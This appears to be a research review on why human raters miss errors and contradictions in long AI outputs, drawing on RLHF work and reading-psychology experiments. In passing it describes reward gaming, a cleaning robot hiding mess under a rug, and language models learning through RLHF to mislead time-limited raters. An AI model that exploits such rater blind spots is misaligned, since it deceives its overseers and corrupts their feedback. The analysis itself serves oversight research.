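# Limits of human oversight for long AI outputs that evaluators cannot fully attend to

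## Why long outputs are a distinct problem for human judgment

Human oversight of AI consists largely of people reading what AI systems produce and judging whether it is good. These people, called raters, do this to train a model, to test it, or to decide whether a finished piece of work is acceptable. To judge a short answer, a rater mainly needs to know the subject. But models now also write reports, stories and code changes that run to many thousands of words, and a rater may not finish reading them, or may finish without keeping track of what they contain. Here, a long output is one that the rater doesn't have time to read closely, so a 5,000-word story is long for a rater with five minutes but not for one with an afternoon.

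Suppose a city transport department asks a model for a report on replacing its diesel buses with electric ones, and the report runs to 9,000 words. According to section 2, about 1,000 words in, the depot's grid connection can charge at most 40 buses a night. Section 9, some 7,000 words later, recommends buying 65 buses and charging all of them at the depot every night on the existing connection. Each passage reads well and could be true on its own, but they cannot both be true. Such a conflict between two places in an output is an inconsistency. The same report has a table in section 4 where costs of 2, 3 and 4 million add up to 10 million. That is a local error, which a rater can see by reading one passage alone. The difference matters when raters read only part of the report, because a rater who reads a random half of the passages has a one-in-two chance of reading the bad table but only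 about a one-in-four chance of reading both passages on charging.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) gives the ordinary reading time for a 5,000-word story as 15 to 30 minutes. At that speed, the bus report would take roughly 27 to 54 minutes to read, before any checking. Raters can work much faster than that. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 practising lawyers assessed AI-written legal work, with a suggested limit of 20 minutes per evaluation. The median lawyer took 4.7 minutes to score an output against a rubric, a list of set criteria, and 1.9 minutes to pick the better of two outputs. At the reading speeds above, 4.7 minutes is enough for between 800 and 1,600 words. The same lawyers might well have spent longer on a longer document, but they would have needed many times as long to read all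 of the bus report.

### From a reading to a score, a sign-off or a reward

A rater's judgment is then used without the reasoning behind it, most simply as a test score. *Overview of the NTCIR-19 Automatic Evaluation of LLMs 2 (AEOLLM-2) Task* (2026) describes a contest for automatic graders of long AI-written text. For readability, two annotators score each document from 0 to 10, a third steps in if their scores differ substantially, and the average becomes the reference score. If the bus report went through a similar procedure, two raters who both missed the conflict over charging might each give it an 8. Nobody would call the third rater, and the score would seem reliable because the two raters agreed, even though both had missed the same problem.

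Few studies have many other safeguards to catch errors that an evaluator misses. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 284 computational linguistics papers that used people to evaluate medium and long AI-written text. Among papers that reported the number of annotators, the median was three, and only 22% of papers described any procedure for ensuring annotation quality. Human evaluation is also becoming less common. By the review's count, 55% of long-text papers at the EMNLP conference used it in 2023 and 41% in 2025. Researchers increasingly use the remaining human scores to check AI judges, so errors that people miss can carry over into automatic grading.

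When evaluators quickly compare two long documents, their preference may partly be for the longer one. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* recovered the intended quality order better by comparing outputs than by scoring them, but the better outputs were nearly always longer. When Yang and colleagues regenerated the weaker output to be longer than the excellent one and asked the lawyers again, the share of choices favoring the excellent output fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. The researchers point out, however, that length in legal work can reflect real thoroughness.

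A judgment can also be used to decide whether to accept an output, as when somebody approves the report and the city orders 65 buses. Such decisions are now routine inside AI companies. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, cite statements by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. They also note that, in the scale Anthropic uses to describe AI-led work, a human supervises and approves outputs but does not have to understand them. Making review compulsory does not solve this. *READY or Not* (2026) warns that it can give false assurance when reviewers cannot do the checking.

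The third destination is training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a model on rewards that they derive from human judgments. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the basic pipeline in three steps. Developers start with a language model that can already follow requests. They collect human preferences between outputs and use them to train a reward model, a second model that takes an output and returns a number. Then they adjust the language model so that its outputs get higher numbers. In the common version of the middle step, the reward model gives two bus reports A and B the rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$, and the probability that a rater prefers A is

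$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

When $r_A$ exceeds $r_B$ by 1, the rater has a 73% chance of picking A. Training sets the rewards to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. If raters keep preferring the fluent report with the contradiction to a plainer one without it, $r_A$ rises above $r_B$, and the data don't show that the raters never saw the contradiction.

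*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) distinguishes three quantities: what the developers want, which experts without a time limit could establish; what individual raters approve under a time limit; and what the reward model returns. The reward signal, which makes some behaviour more likely and other behaviour less likely, comes from the reward model and inherits the raters' blind spots.

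RLHF is now only one part of the training that follows a model's initial training on text. Developers can check answers automatically for mathematics and much of coding, but a report on buses has no correct answer to check against, so a person or an AI has to judge it. AI feedback has taken over part of the raters' work. Lambert reports that leading labs still treat human preference data as a competitive asset, though the balance between human and AI preferences in the latest models is not public.

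### Three reasons for a miss

If the rater approves the bus report, one explanation is that they skimmed section 9 or never read it. This is plausible, since Lambert lists the disproportionate influence of an output's beginning on raters' choices as a known bias of preference data. Another is that the rater read both passages but missed the conflict because they had forgotten the figure of 40 by section 9. A third is that the rater lacked the knowledge to see the problem. If section 2 had given the connection's capacity in kilovolt-amperes instead of buses, only someone who knew how much power a bus charger draws could have spotted the conflict.

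All three failures produce the same approval, so the approval alone doesn't show which one occurred. More time helps an evaluator who left pages unread, and an electrical engineer can help one who didn't understand kilovolt-amperes. Neither obviously helps an evaluator who read both passages and failed to connect them.

Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) make a similar distinction in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They class simple mistakes from limited time, attention or care as tractable, meaning that better practice within RLHF could address them, and tasks too difficult for people to judge as a fundamental limitation. They add that a shortage of time or attention can amount to not having the information at all. An evaluator who leaves a section of a long output unread is in that position.

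The word "tractable" seems optimistic for long outputs. The straightforward cure for inattention is to give evaluators more time per item, which costs more with every page. Casper and colleagues themselves list the trade-off between the cost and quality of feedback among the fundamental problems, with long conversations as their example. Their evidence for the difficulty of judging is also less clear-cut than it looks. They cite a 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues in which people with unlimited time missed over half of the critical errors in model-written summaries. These people could have missed the errors because they lacked knowledge or because they failed to notice a conflict between a summary and the passage in front of them.

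### Counting what a rater catches

Suppose the bus report contains ten errors, seven local ones and three inconsistencies. A rater marks eight places, of which six are real errors, all local, and two are false alarms. Recall, the share of actual errors that a checker finds, is 6 out of 10, or 60%. Precision, the share of reported errors that are real, is 6 out of 8, or 75%. Both figures look respectable even though the rater missed all three inconsistencies.

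The false positive rate, as Wen and colleagues use the term, is the share of wrong outputs that raters accept as right. If 20 reports contain a serious error and raters approve 8 of them, the rate is 40%. "Positive" here means a verdict of "correct" on the whole output; a false alarm about a sound passage lowers precision instead. A rater can have low recall without raising the false positive rate. For example, a rater who finds one of ten errors in a report and sends it back has a recall of 10% but has still made the right decision. That may be enough for a pass-or-fail test, but it is not enough for the department, which wants to correct the report and then use it.

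### What scalable oversight set out to solve

Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to keep supervision accurate when outputs are too hard or too long for unaided people to judge. The idea began as a response to limited time. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes an office-cleaning robot whose designers would like to reward it according to how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours. Nobody has time to do this for every training example, so the designers use a quicker signal, such as whether any dirt is visible, and a robot that hides the mess under the rug scores well. The user knows what a clean office is but has a limited "oversight budget" for checking.

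By 2022 the emphasis had moved to knowledge and skill. Bowman and colleagues define the problem as supervising "systems that potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task". Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) likewise concerns feedback on the output of a superhuman AI, under the newer name "amplified oversight". Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) explain in a footnote to *Human-AI Complementarity* that the name changed because "scalable oversight" could also mean oversight of a large number of inputs. In their experiments, people checked single sentences for factual accuracy, because reliable correct answers were easier to collect for sentences than for whole responses. This is a sensible way to study what raters know and can look up, but it does not test whether they notice that one sentence contradicts another 7,000 words earlier.

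Recent work still treats the amount of human review required as a separate concern from the difficulty of the outputs. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) lists the cost of frequent human evaluation beside the difficulty of complex outputs, and *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) separates agents that act faster than people can review from agents that work outside the reviewer's expertise. Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human oversight long before the output exceeds expert understanding, and they know of no literature on scaling human oversight to large volumes. Their concern is the code and experiments from automated AI research, which include many separate items as well as long ones. An overseer with a thousand short answers can read fifty of them properly and estimate how good the rest are, but a sample of passages from one long report may easily leave out half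 of a contradiction.

Some of the evidence gathered under the newer definition is about lack of time. One of the two tasks that Bowman and colleagues used was a set of four-choice questions about stories of some 5,000 words, which required a thorough reading but no special knowledge. With five minutes per question and no AI help, participants got 48.6% right, against 93.5% in published results for people without the time limit. The 48.6% excludes a fifth participant, who scored 89% and seemed to the researchers to be an unusually talented speed-reader. The bus report is difficult in a similar way. Evaluators don't need to know more than the model to see that 65 is more than 40, and the failures of concern here are leaving a passage unread and not noticing a conflict.

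### What stories can and cannot tell about raters

Psychologists have long studied contradictions that readers fail to notice, mostly using stories. As in the bus report, the text states a fact and contradicts it much later. For example, a character cannot swim, but several pages later she dives off a pier. The experimenter knows where the contradiction is and can vary the distance between its two halves. Participants normally read all of the text, and they need no expertise to know that non-swimmers avoid deep water. This rules out two of the three reasons for missing a contradiction and leaves the one that is hardest to observe in real rating work.

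Unlike story readers, raters are told to look for errors and often have a reason to try. Wen and colleagues paid raters $3 for each correct judgment on a reading task and $1.50 for each wrong one. The raters still accepted between 41% and 47% of the wrong answers, even before the model had gone through RLHF, so motivation does not prevent misses. But they had three minutes per item and the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (somewhat fewer words), so it is impossible to tell how many of the misses were conflicts that a rater had read and overlooked.

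Search is probably the more serious difference. A rater of the bus report can search for "depot" and have both passages on screen in seconds, but only after thinking to check the claims about charging. Participants in the five-minute story task could also search the text, and they knew from each question what to look for, whereas a rater of the bus report starts without a question. Even so, the participants got about half of the answers wrong.

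Evaluators can also catch errors through expertise. Someone who has run a bus depot might question 65 buses on one connection without remembering section 2. This works for facts about the world, but not for facts that exist only inside the document, such as how many passengers the model said it had counted in a survey.

Some differences put the rater at a disadvantage. A reader who follows a character has some reason to remember facts about her, but few people care as much about the details of a grid connection. Raters can also skip text, which participants in reading experiments mostly cannot. A miss rate from a story experiment is therefore best taken as evidence about what happens once someone has read both passages, and a rater with five minutes to review 9,000 words may not read both.

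## How readers check new text against what came before

A rater who reads all 9,000 words of the bus report will notice the conflict over charging only if they recall section 2's limit of 40 buses when they reach section 9. Readers don't reread section 2 at every new sentence, so something other than deliberate checking has to bring the limit to mind. Psychologists have a fairly detailed account of how this happens in short texts, and it begins with what readers remember.

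### The situation model

As people read, they build a situation model, a mental picture of what the text describes. *Children's comprehension monitoring of multiple situational dimensions of a narrative* (Wassenburg, Beker and colleagues, 2015) covers four of its dimensions: emotion, cause, time and space. Readers also add what they already know. If a story introduces Mary as a vegetarian, the reader infers that she doesn't eat meat, and each later sentence about her has to fit this picture or change it.

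*Cognitive Processes in Discourse Comprehension* (van den Broek and Helder, 2017) describes a reader's mental picture of a text as a network in which causes, logic and shared references connect facts. In this account, readers remember well-connected facts more often than isolated ones. The decision to go electric connects to almost everything in the bus report. But the limit of 40 buses may come up only once, in a paragraph about wiring, and a reader who doesn't yet know that the report will recommend 65 has no particular reason to remember it.

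### How the RI-Val model explains the check

O'Brien and Cook's RI-Val model divides the check into three automatic processes: resonance, integration and validation. *Validation of illustrated texts* (Frick and Schüler, 2026) describes how they follow from one another.

The first step is activation, in which the words "charge" and "depot" call up whatever the reader associates with them, from earlier in the report or from general knowledge. This is the "resonance" in the model's name. Van den Broek and Helder call such processes "dumb" because they return related information whether or not it is useful. The reader may recall the limit of 40, and may also remember waiting at a bus station. Readers recall a fact more readily if they took it in well and associate it closely with the words they are reading.

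Integration starts once at least two ideas are active in working memory, the small amount of information a person can hold and use at one time. The reader links them according to how much their content overlaps. Here, the reader would link the 65 buses to the depot's limit.

Validation is the automatic check of that link against earlier text and general knowledge. *More than true or false* adds the reader's prior beliefs to what the new text has to match. The check works by simple pattern matching, so a link can pass because enough features agree, even though the relation between them is wrong. In the standard example, many people accept the sentence "Moses took two of each kind of animal on the Ark" even when told to pay close attention. It was Noah, but Moses is also a major Old Testament figure and fits the sentence well enough.

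These processes start one after another, then overlap and continue after the reader has moved to the next sentence. Readers move on when their understanding seems good enough, a point O'Brien and Cook call the coherence threshold. A reader with a low threshold may already be in the next sentence when a mismatch registers.

*Shifting the Coherence Threshold* (Sonia, Handy and O'Brien, 2020) showed that readers' threshold for moving on can shift. The passages began by saying that a man called Tom either read the newspaper every morning or avoided the news because it depressed him. Several sentences later, Tom "enjoyed staying up to date with current events", which contradicts the second opening. In the second half, Tom learned that either Noah or Moses had brought the animals onto the ark. After the consistent opening, readers spent only 3 milliseconds longer on the Moses sentence than on the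 Noah sentence, then slowed by 179 milliseconds on the next sentence. After the contradictory opening, they slowed by 286 milliseconds on the Moses sentence itself. The earlier contradiction had apparently made them check more before moving on.

The higher threshold lasted through a forced two-second pause between the halves. It did not last when readers answered a comprehension question at that point, and they again slowed only on the sentence following Moses. *Text-Based Manipulation of the Coherence Threshold* (2021) reports that the effect also lasted through additional filler text. If raters behave the same way, they could check the rest of an output less closely after a flawless opening than after an early mistake.

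### Automatic monitoring and deliberate checking

RI-Val deals mainly with detection. Richter and colleagues' two-step model of validation also covers what the reader does next, as van Moort, Koornneef and colleagues (2022) explain in *Validation Processes and Reading Purpose*. The first step, epistemic monitoring, is the routine detection of inconsistencies. As in RI-Val, it takes little effort and does not depend on the reader's goals. The second step, epistemic elaboration, is the slower work of resolving a problem, for example by thinking of an explanation or looking for evidence. Readers do this only if they are motivated and have enough mental capacity to spare.

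A rater who briefly senses that section 9 is harder to follow than it should be will not make a correction unless they move from monitoring to elaboration by stopping to ask why. Van den Broek and Helder argue that readers make this effort when automatic processing does not meet their standards of coherence, which are their often unstated criteria for understanding a text well enough. These standards vary with the reader's purpose, interest, tiredness and distractions, so the same rater might stop at a problem in the morning and read past it in the afternoon.

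Neither model is complete. *Expecting the unexpected* found that the usual effect of world knowledge on comprehension weakened or reversed when a scenario was a dream, and RI-Val can explain this result only in part. Readers seem to change what they count as a mismatch depending on the kind of text they think they are reading.

### The vegetarian and the cheeseburger

Most of the evidence for validation comes from experiments that use the contradiction paradigm. The best-known example is a story about Mary, from Albrecht and O'Brien (1993). In one version she is a strict vegetarian. *Neural Correlates of Coherence-Break Detection During Reading of Narratives* (Helder, van den Broek and colleagues, 2017) describes her as a fan of fast food in the control version. After a few sentences about other things, Mary orders a cheeseburger. Participants read one sentence at a time and press a key to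 see the next. The computer records how long they spend on the cheeseburger sentence and usually on the sentence after it, in case the effect is delayed.

The cheeseburger sentence is identical in both versions, so its length and vocabulary cannot explain a difference in reading time. If people read it more slowly after the vegetarian introduction, that introduction must still be affecting them. According to Helder and colleagues, this requires "vegetarian" and "cheeseburger" to be active in working memory together, and the reader must integrate them and check them against the knowledge that vegetarians don't eat meat. If "vegetarian" never comes back to mind, the sentence should take no longer to read than in the control version.

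A reader who has just seen the words "fast food" may find "cheeseburger" easier to read, which would speed up reading of the control version and make the contradiction seem to slow readers more than it does. The stories in *Minding the load or loading the mind* (de Bruïne, Jolles and van den Broek, 2021) differ in whether only the control version mentions the repeated word beforehand. In one, a girl called Mia lives either in a house with a big garden or on the sixth floor without a garden, and she later eats cookies in the garden. Both versions mention a garden beforehand, so repeating the word cannot explain the slowdown. In another, a boy gets either a drum kit or a guitar, and the neighbors then complain about his drum kit. Only the consistent version mentions drums before the complaint. Easier reading in the control stories may therefore explain some of the average slowdown, though probably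 not all of it.

A slowdown also doesn't show that the reader knows anything is wrong. Frick and Schüler cite an experiment by Singer and colleagues in which readers slowed down at contradictions, but a separate group, asked to judge every sentence of the same texts, accepted nearly half of the contradictions. Reading times are therefore better evidence of whether the automatic check ran than of whether a rater would report the error.

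### Distance and a full working memory

De Bruïne and colleagues tested distance and memory load together, with 161 adults and 32 six-sentence stories. The fact about the garden either came immediately before the sentence that contradicted it or was separated from it by three sentences of about ten words each. Participants saw a letter after each sentence. One group ignored the letters, another judged whether each one rhymed with a Dutch word, and a third had to remember them all until the end of the story. The table gives the extra time readers spent on a contradictory sentence, as percentages converted from the researchers' log-scale estimates.

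| Task during reading | Conflicting sentences adjacent | Three sentences in between |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the letters | 32% | 17% |
| Judge rhymes | 25% | 12% |
| Remember six letters | 10% | 12% |

For people who were simply reading, putting about 30 words of unrelated text between the conflicting sentences cut the slowdown roughly in half. Remembering letters reduced it to a similar level even when the sentences were adjacent, which suggests that readers need spare capacity to compare a new fact with an earlier one, even when the two are close together. Judging rhymes reduced the slowdown much less than remembering letters did when the sentences were adjacent, so interruption alone does not explain the effect of remembering letters.

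An earlier experiment by the same researchers showed a larger effect of load. They had 41 students read 64 stories, half of them while remembering six digits. Contradictions slowed reading by about 16% without the digits and by 3% with them, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Yet the students answered 85% of the comprehension questions correctly under load, compared with 88% without it. Under load, they understood the stories but showed almost no sign of comparing one sentence with another. Asking raters a few factual questions about a report would therefore show whether they had read it, but might be a poor test of whether they had checked it.

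The details are less certain than the overall effect of load. In the experiment with letters, the three groups did not differ reliably when the conflicting sentences were far apart, although the digits had made a clear difference at the same distance. The finding that distance matters only without a load was also not significant in a stricter analysis. The importance of load is hard to reconcile with theories in which detection takes almost no mental effort. Van Moort and colleagues, however, found that participants' working memory made no difference to how much contradictory sentences slowed them. Perhaps ordinary reading leaves most people enough capacity for the check, while remembering six letters uses up nearly all of it. A rater keeping a dozen scoring criteria in mind may also have little capacity left, but none of these experiments tested that.

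The type of fact may matter too, at least for children. Wassenburg and colleagues gave 192 children aged 8 to 13 stories with conflicts about emotion, cause, time or space. When the conflicting sentences were adjacent, the children's reading times showed signs of checking for emotion and cause, but not for time or space. With four sentences in between, only emotional conflicts still had an effect. Earlier work found that adults track all four, so these results don't show that raters ignore dates and places.

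### Overlap in meaning

Readers are more likely to remember an earlier fact if the new sentence resembles it. Beker, Jolles and colleagues (2016), in *Learning from texts*, list the kinds of overlap that help, such as the same person, action or setting. They warn that readers may not reactivate earlier text when overlap is low. In the bus report, both passages use the word "depot". If section 2 had discussed "the supply at the Northgate site" and section 9 "overnight charging of the fleet", the wording would have helped the reader much less.

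Beker and colleagues found that when two texts overlap strongly, an explanation in the first can help readers with a puzzling sentence in the second. They had 27 students read about invented subjects such as the rulver, a brown animal that is hard to see in white snow. Students took 2,904 milliseconds on average to read such puzzling sentences, compared with 2,619 when there was no puzzle (the rulver was white). When a separate text just before had explained that the rulver's fur turns white in winter, the average fell to 2,685 milliseconds, even though students answered a comprehension question between the two texts. The explanation also contained the word "white", so repetition may have contributed here as well. The researchers deliberately kept overlap high, so the experiment doesn't measure how much of this benefit is lost when overlap is weak. For that, they rely on older findings that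 readers take longer to work out what a word refers to when it shares few features with the earlier mention.

Overlap can also hide an error. Section 9's resemblance to section 2 helps readers recall the limit of 40, but readers overlook the wrong name because Moses resembles Noah. They might miss a plausible wrong figure in an otherwise accurate sentence for the same reason.

Having the earlier text available does not help much if readers don't look at it. *What Can Eye Movements Tell Us about Higher Level Comprehension?* tracked people's eyes as they read passages in which a later phrase referred incorrectly to something mentioned earlier. The difficulty this caused appeared only in measures of later processing, such as looking back and rereading. Most backward looks stayed within the same line, and relatively few went back more than one or two lines, which was not far enough to reach the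 original mention. Readers mostly dealt with the problem from memory, even though the original mention was still on the page.

### Conflicts with the text and conflicts with knowledge

Readers also check text against what they know about the world, and conflicts with that knowledge seem to disturb them more. *What you read vs. what you know* (van Moort, 2022) brings together experiments in which false statements about well-known history generally disrupted reading more strongly and for longer than conflicts with the preceding text did.

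Van Moort and colleagues used the same kind of material with 120 students and 40 texts. In one text, the Statue of Liberty was either completed or seemingly doomed by money problems, and a target sentence then stated that it was, or was not, delivered to the United States. The target sentence could therefore conflict with the preceding text, with history, with both or with neither. Historically false sentences took 327 milliseconds longer to read than true ones, and sentences that conflicted with the text took 214 milliseconds longer than those that fitted it. The comparison is not quite fair, because the preceding text only cast doubt on the target sentence rather than contradicting it outright.

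Falsehoods slowed readers by about 15% when little in the text was new to them and by 9% when much of it was. Familiarity with the subject made no detectable difference to how much conflicts within the text slowed them. A depot manager's experience may therefore do little to help them notice contradictions inside the bus report.

### What changes when people read to study

The same experiment tested something close to asking raters to be careful. Van Moort and colleagues told one group to memorize the texts for a test the next day. They told the other group only to read attentively, without mentioning that it would also take the test.

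People reading to study took 2,723 milliseconds per target sentence, compared with 2,488 for the others. But the study group was slower on all kinds of target sentences, and the researchers found no evidence that it checked them against the earlier text any differently. When the results are averaged by group, a conflict with the earlier text added about 240 milliseconds for people reading to study and 190 for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

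On the researchers' logarithmic scale, a conflict with the text slowed reading by about 8% on average, and the study instruction added an estimated 2 percentage points, with a margin of error of roughly 4 points. The true effect of the instruction could be zero or large enough to matter, so the result does not show that goals have no effect. It does fit the claim in both models that detection is routine and largely outside the reader's control.

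The effect on memory was clearer. The next day, the study group answered correctly for 80% of the target sentences that had fitted the preceding text, compared with roughly 70% in the other group. For sentences that had conflicted with it, both groups scored about 70%. Van Moort and colleagues suggest that readers may have left these conflicts unresolved or adjusted the new sentence in memory to fit. A conscientious rater who made such an adjustment with the bus report might decide that section 9 must be based on a bigger connection, and so find no conflict to report.

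Telling raters to "read carefully" may therefore make them read more slowly and remember more, without making them much better at noticing contradictions. However, neither group in the experiment had to look for contradictions, as raters often do, and more specific demands do seem to help. Sonia and colleagues describe an experiment by Williams, Cook and O'Brien in which readers who had to answer several questions after each passage slowed down on the Moses sentence itself instead of one sentence later. Van Moort and colleagues cite work by Rapp and others in which people who had to correct or highlight errors as they read were less influenced by misinformation afterwards. Giving raters a specific task is therefore probably better than asking them to take more care.

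### From short passages to long reports

All of this evidence comes from very short texts, most of them under 250 words. De Bruïne and colleagues' stories are about 60 words long, and van Moort and colleagues' texts average 121. Frick and Schüler's are about 190 words, with around 70 words of background between the critical fact and the sentence that tests it. The sample passage from Sonia and colleagues is longer, at about 330 words. Only about 100 words separate Tom's dislike of the news from the sentence that contradicts it, whereas the gap in the bus report is 7,000 words.

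Applying these results to long outputs is therefore an inference, and the numbers do not extrapolate. The effect cannot keep halving every 30 words, because readers do notice contradictions between chapters of a novel. In RI-Val, a fact can come to mind from any distance if the reader took it in well and the new sentence resembles it closely enough, so a limit that the report explains at length and mentions again in sections 4 and 7 could still come to mind in section 9. A limit that appears once is much less likely to, since thousands of words about other buses, costs and depots will have given the reader many other things to associate with the word "charge".

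## How many inconsistencies readers and viewers miss

A rater who slows down at section 9 of the bus report may still approve it, so oversight depends on how often people report a conflict. Researchers measure this by asking people to judge the text. When they did this with very short stories, readers who knew they were looking for contradictions still missed between a third and a half of them.

### One kind of contradiction, three tasks

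*Text validation* (Singer, Spear and Rodrigo-Tamarit, 2023) reports three experiments that differed mainly in what readers had to do with the critical sentence. Some of these sentences clashed conspicuously with a concept introduced earlier, and others went against a character's established traits.

In the first experiment, people read at their own pace and slowed down at inconsistencies, as readers usually do. In the second, readers had to judge whether the critical sentences were consistent with the story, and they missed almost half of the inconsistencies. In the third, the researchers turned the critical sentences into explicit questions. Readers then did about as well when the story contradicted the sentence as when it agreed with it, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant.

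The third result helps explain the second. Readers who accept a contradictory sentence may have forgotten the earlier fact, or they may still know it but not have applied it. If they had forgotten it, they should have kept doing badly on the contradictions when asked a question, because a question can't restore a forgotten fact. The question was also not a much better reminder than the original sentence, which it only reworded. Singer and colleagues conclude that readers in the second experiment overlooked discrepancies they had the knowledge to detect.

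Some of those readers may have had doubts but kept them to themselves, because calling a sentence inconsistent means accusing the text of a mistake. Answering a question only requires saying what happened, so the question could have helped people who half-noticed a problem as well as people who noticed nothing.

Singer and colleagues also propose that the automatic check catches conflicts that readers never become aware of. This is plausible, but the slowdown and the misses were measured in different tasks, and an average slowdown could come entirely from the readers who noticed the inconsistencies. Frick and Schüler cite work by Tibken and colleagues in which slowing down at inconsistencies was only weakly related to identifying them. That weak relationship fits the proposal better than the averages alone do.

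### Judging every sentence

Frick and Schüler used the same judgment task and added pictures. In one of their stories, Henry and Arthur walk through a park and see some men playing a card game. Later, Arthur wants to go back to the chess game. The consistent version changes one word, so that the men are playing chess when Henry and Arthur first see them. Participants read one sentence at a time and pressed one key if it fitted everything before it and another if it didn't. The instructions included a story with a contradiction marked and explained, so participants knew what to look for.

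In the first experiment, 180 people each read 20 stories. Each person judged roughly 310 sentences, ten of which contradicted something earlier, and participants flagged 57% of the contradictions. They also flagged between 1% and 2% of the ordinary sentences leading up to them. Because ordinary sentences were so much more common, only about half of the sentences participants flagged were contradictions, by a rough calculation from the averages.

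A drawing of the card game made no detectable difference to how many people flagged the later mention of chess, although the researchers had expected it to make the mention stand out. In two further experiments, with 276 and 233 participants, they added stories in which the text mentioned only "a game" and the picture showed that it was cards. The table gives the share of people who flagged the chess sentence, or its equivalent in the other stories.

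| What came before the chess sentence | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text says cards, no picture | 56% | 62% | 65% |
| Text says cards, picture shows cards | 58% | 61% | 68% |
| Text says "a game", picture shows cards | not tested | 42% | 56% |
| Text says "a game", no picture (no conflict) | not tested | 25% | 27% |
| Text says chess, no picture (no conflict) | 5% | not tested | not tested |

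Readers missed more conflicts when only the picture contradicted the text. Some participants in the second experiment were unsure whether the pictures counted, so in the third the researchers explained an example of a picture contradicting a sentence. Detection rose from 42% to 56%, which was still lower than for conflicts within the text. Frick and Schüler suggest that comparing a picture with a sentence takes extra mental effort, or that readers trust text more and treat pictures as decoration. A rater might likewise miss a conflict between a chart in the bus report and a paragraph several pages later.

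The fourth row is a reason to doubt the higher figures in the table. Those stories contained no contradiction, yet about a quarter of readers flagged the chess sentence, perhaps because nobody had mentioned chess before. A reader who had forgotten the card game could have pressed the right key for the same reason. Suppose a share $d$ of readers really noticed the conflict in the second experiment, and the rest were as suspicious of a new word as the readers in the fourth row. Then

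$$d + (1 - d) \times 0.25 = 0.62$$

which gives $d = 0.49$. The same calculation for the third experiment turns 65% into 52%. This is only a correction for guessing and its assumption may be wrong, but it brings both results close to what Singer and colleagues found.

Other features of the task probably lowered the detection rate. Both practice stories in the first experiment were consistent, almost every sentence was sound, and participants had to accept the opening sentence of each story. Seven of the 180 participants accepted every sentence they saw, and excluding them would raise the detection rate from 57% to about 59%. Some readers may also have decided that the men played both games. Because each judgment was final, a reader who noticed the mistake one sentence later could not go back and report it.

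Raters can go back over the text, but when they review good AI output, almost all the sentences they read are sound too, so they may develop the same habit of approving.

### Remembering the fact and missing the conflict

After the last story in the first two experiments, Frick and Schüler gave participants an unannounced memory test. One question was what game the men in the park were playing. In the first experiment, among people who had read the contradictory version without a picture, 66% chose cards and another 12% chose both cards and chess. About 78% of answers therefore included cards, the original fact, although readers had flagged only 56% of the contradictions.

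Even if everyone who flagged a contradiction also remembered the original fact, readers accepted the chess sentence and later picked out the card game in at least 22% of cases. Some of these will be lucky guesses, since the test had only four options, but forgetting can't explain all the misses. This evidence is independent of Singer and colleagues' questions.

With pictures, the share of answers that included cards rose to 83%, but detection hardly changed. Pictures seem to have helped people remember the fact without helping them use it. In van Moort and colleagues' experiment, telling people to read for a test similarly improved their memory without clearly improving how well they checked the text against earlier passages. If a transport department gave its rater a summary of section 2 to memorize, the rater might likewise remember the section better without catching more inconsistencies.

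### Moses and the wrong question

People can miss an error even when they answer a direct question that contains it. In the Moses illusion, which Erickson and Mattson described in 1981, people are usually asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Many answer "two" without objecting that the ark was Noah's.

This looks like the opposite of Singer and colleagues' third experiment because the two kinds of question direct attention to different things. People answer the Moses question with a number and can take the name for granted. Someone who had to say who took the animals on the ark would be much more likely to think of Noah. Similarly, a reader of the bus report who was asked "How long will it take to charge the 65 buses?" could miss the conflict, but one who was asked "How many buses can the depot charge in a night?" would look for the limit of 40.

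Good questions could therefore help readers find many of the conflicts they miss when told only to look for problems. But someone has to write those questions, and a rater starting on the bus report doesn't know what to ask.

### Errors that readers repair without noticing

Readers also overlook slips smaller than a wrong name. In *Why do readers fail to notice word transpositions, omissions, and repetitions?*, Huang and Staub (2021) repeated a "the", left out a "to" and swapped two neighbouring words in the opening paragraph of *The Old Man and the Sea*. They expect many skilled readers to miss at least one of these errors.

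Mirault and colleagues review an experiment in which they asked people to judge quickly whether five-word French sentences were grammatical. Some sentences had two words swapped, as in the equivalent of "The white was cat big". Participants misjudged 12–16% of these, compared with about 3% of correct sentences and of ungrammatical ones that no simple swap could repair. People miss small slips even when they see one sentence at a time and the task encourages them to look for mistakes, so wandering attention explains only some failures to notice errors.

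Huang and Staub think that readers may be inferring what the writer meant. In this account, which Gibson and colleagues developed, the reader weighs how likely an intended sentence is and how easily it could have turned into the sentence on the page:

$$P(\text{intended} \mid \text{seen}) \propto P(\text{intended}) \times P(\text{seen} \mid \text{intended})$$

"The mother gave the candle the daughter" makes little sense as written, so readers tend to understand it as "The mother gave the candle to the daughter." That meaning is plausible, and "to" is an easy word to drop. Gibson and colleagues found that people made fewer such corrections when many other sentences in the experiment were implausible, because an odd sentence was then less likely to be a mistake.

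If raters treat facts the way these readers treat words, fluent AI writing could encourage them to mentally correct its mistakes. When almost everything in a report makes sense, a rater has good reason to assume that an odd statement does too. None of these experiments tested this with conflicting facts, and a missing "to" is a much smaller problem than 25 buses that cannot charge.

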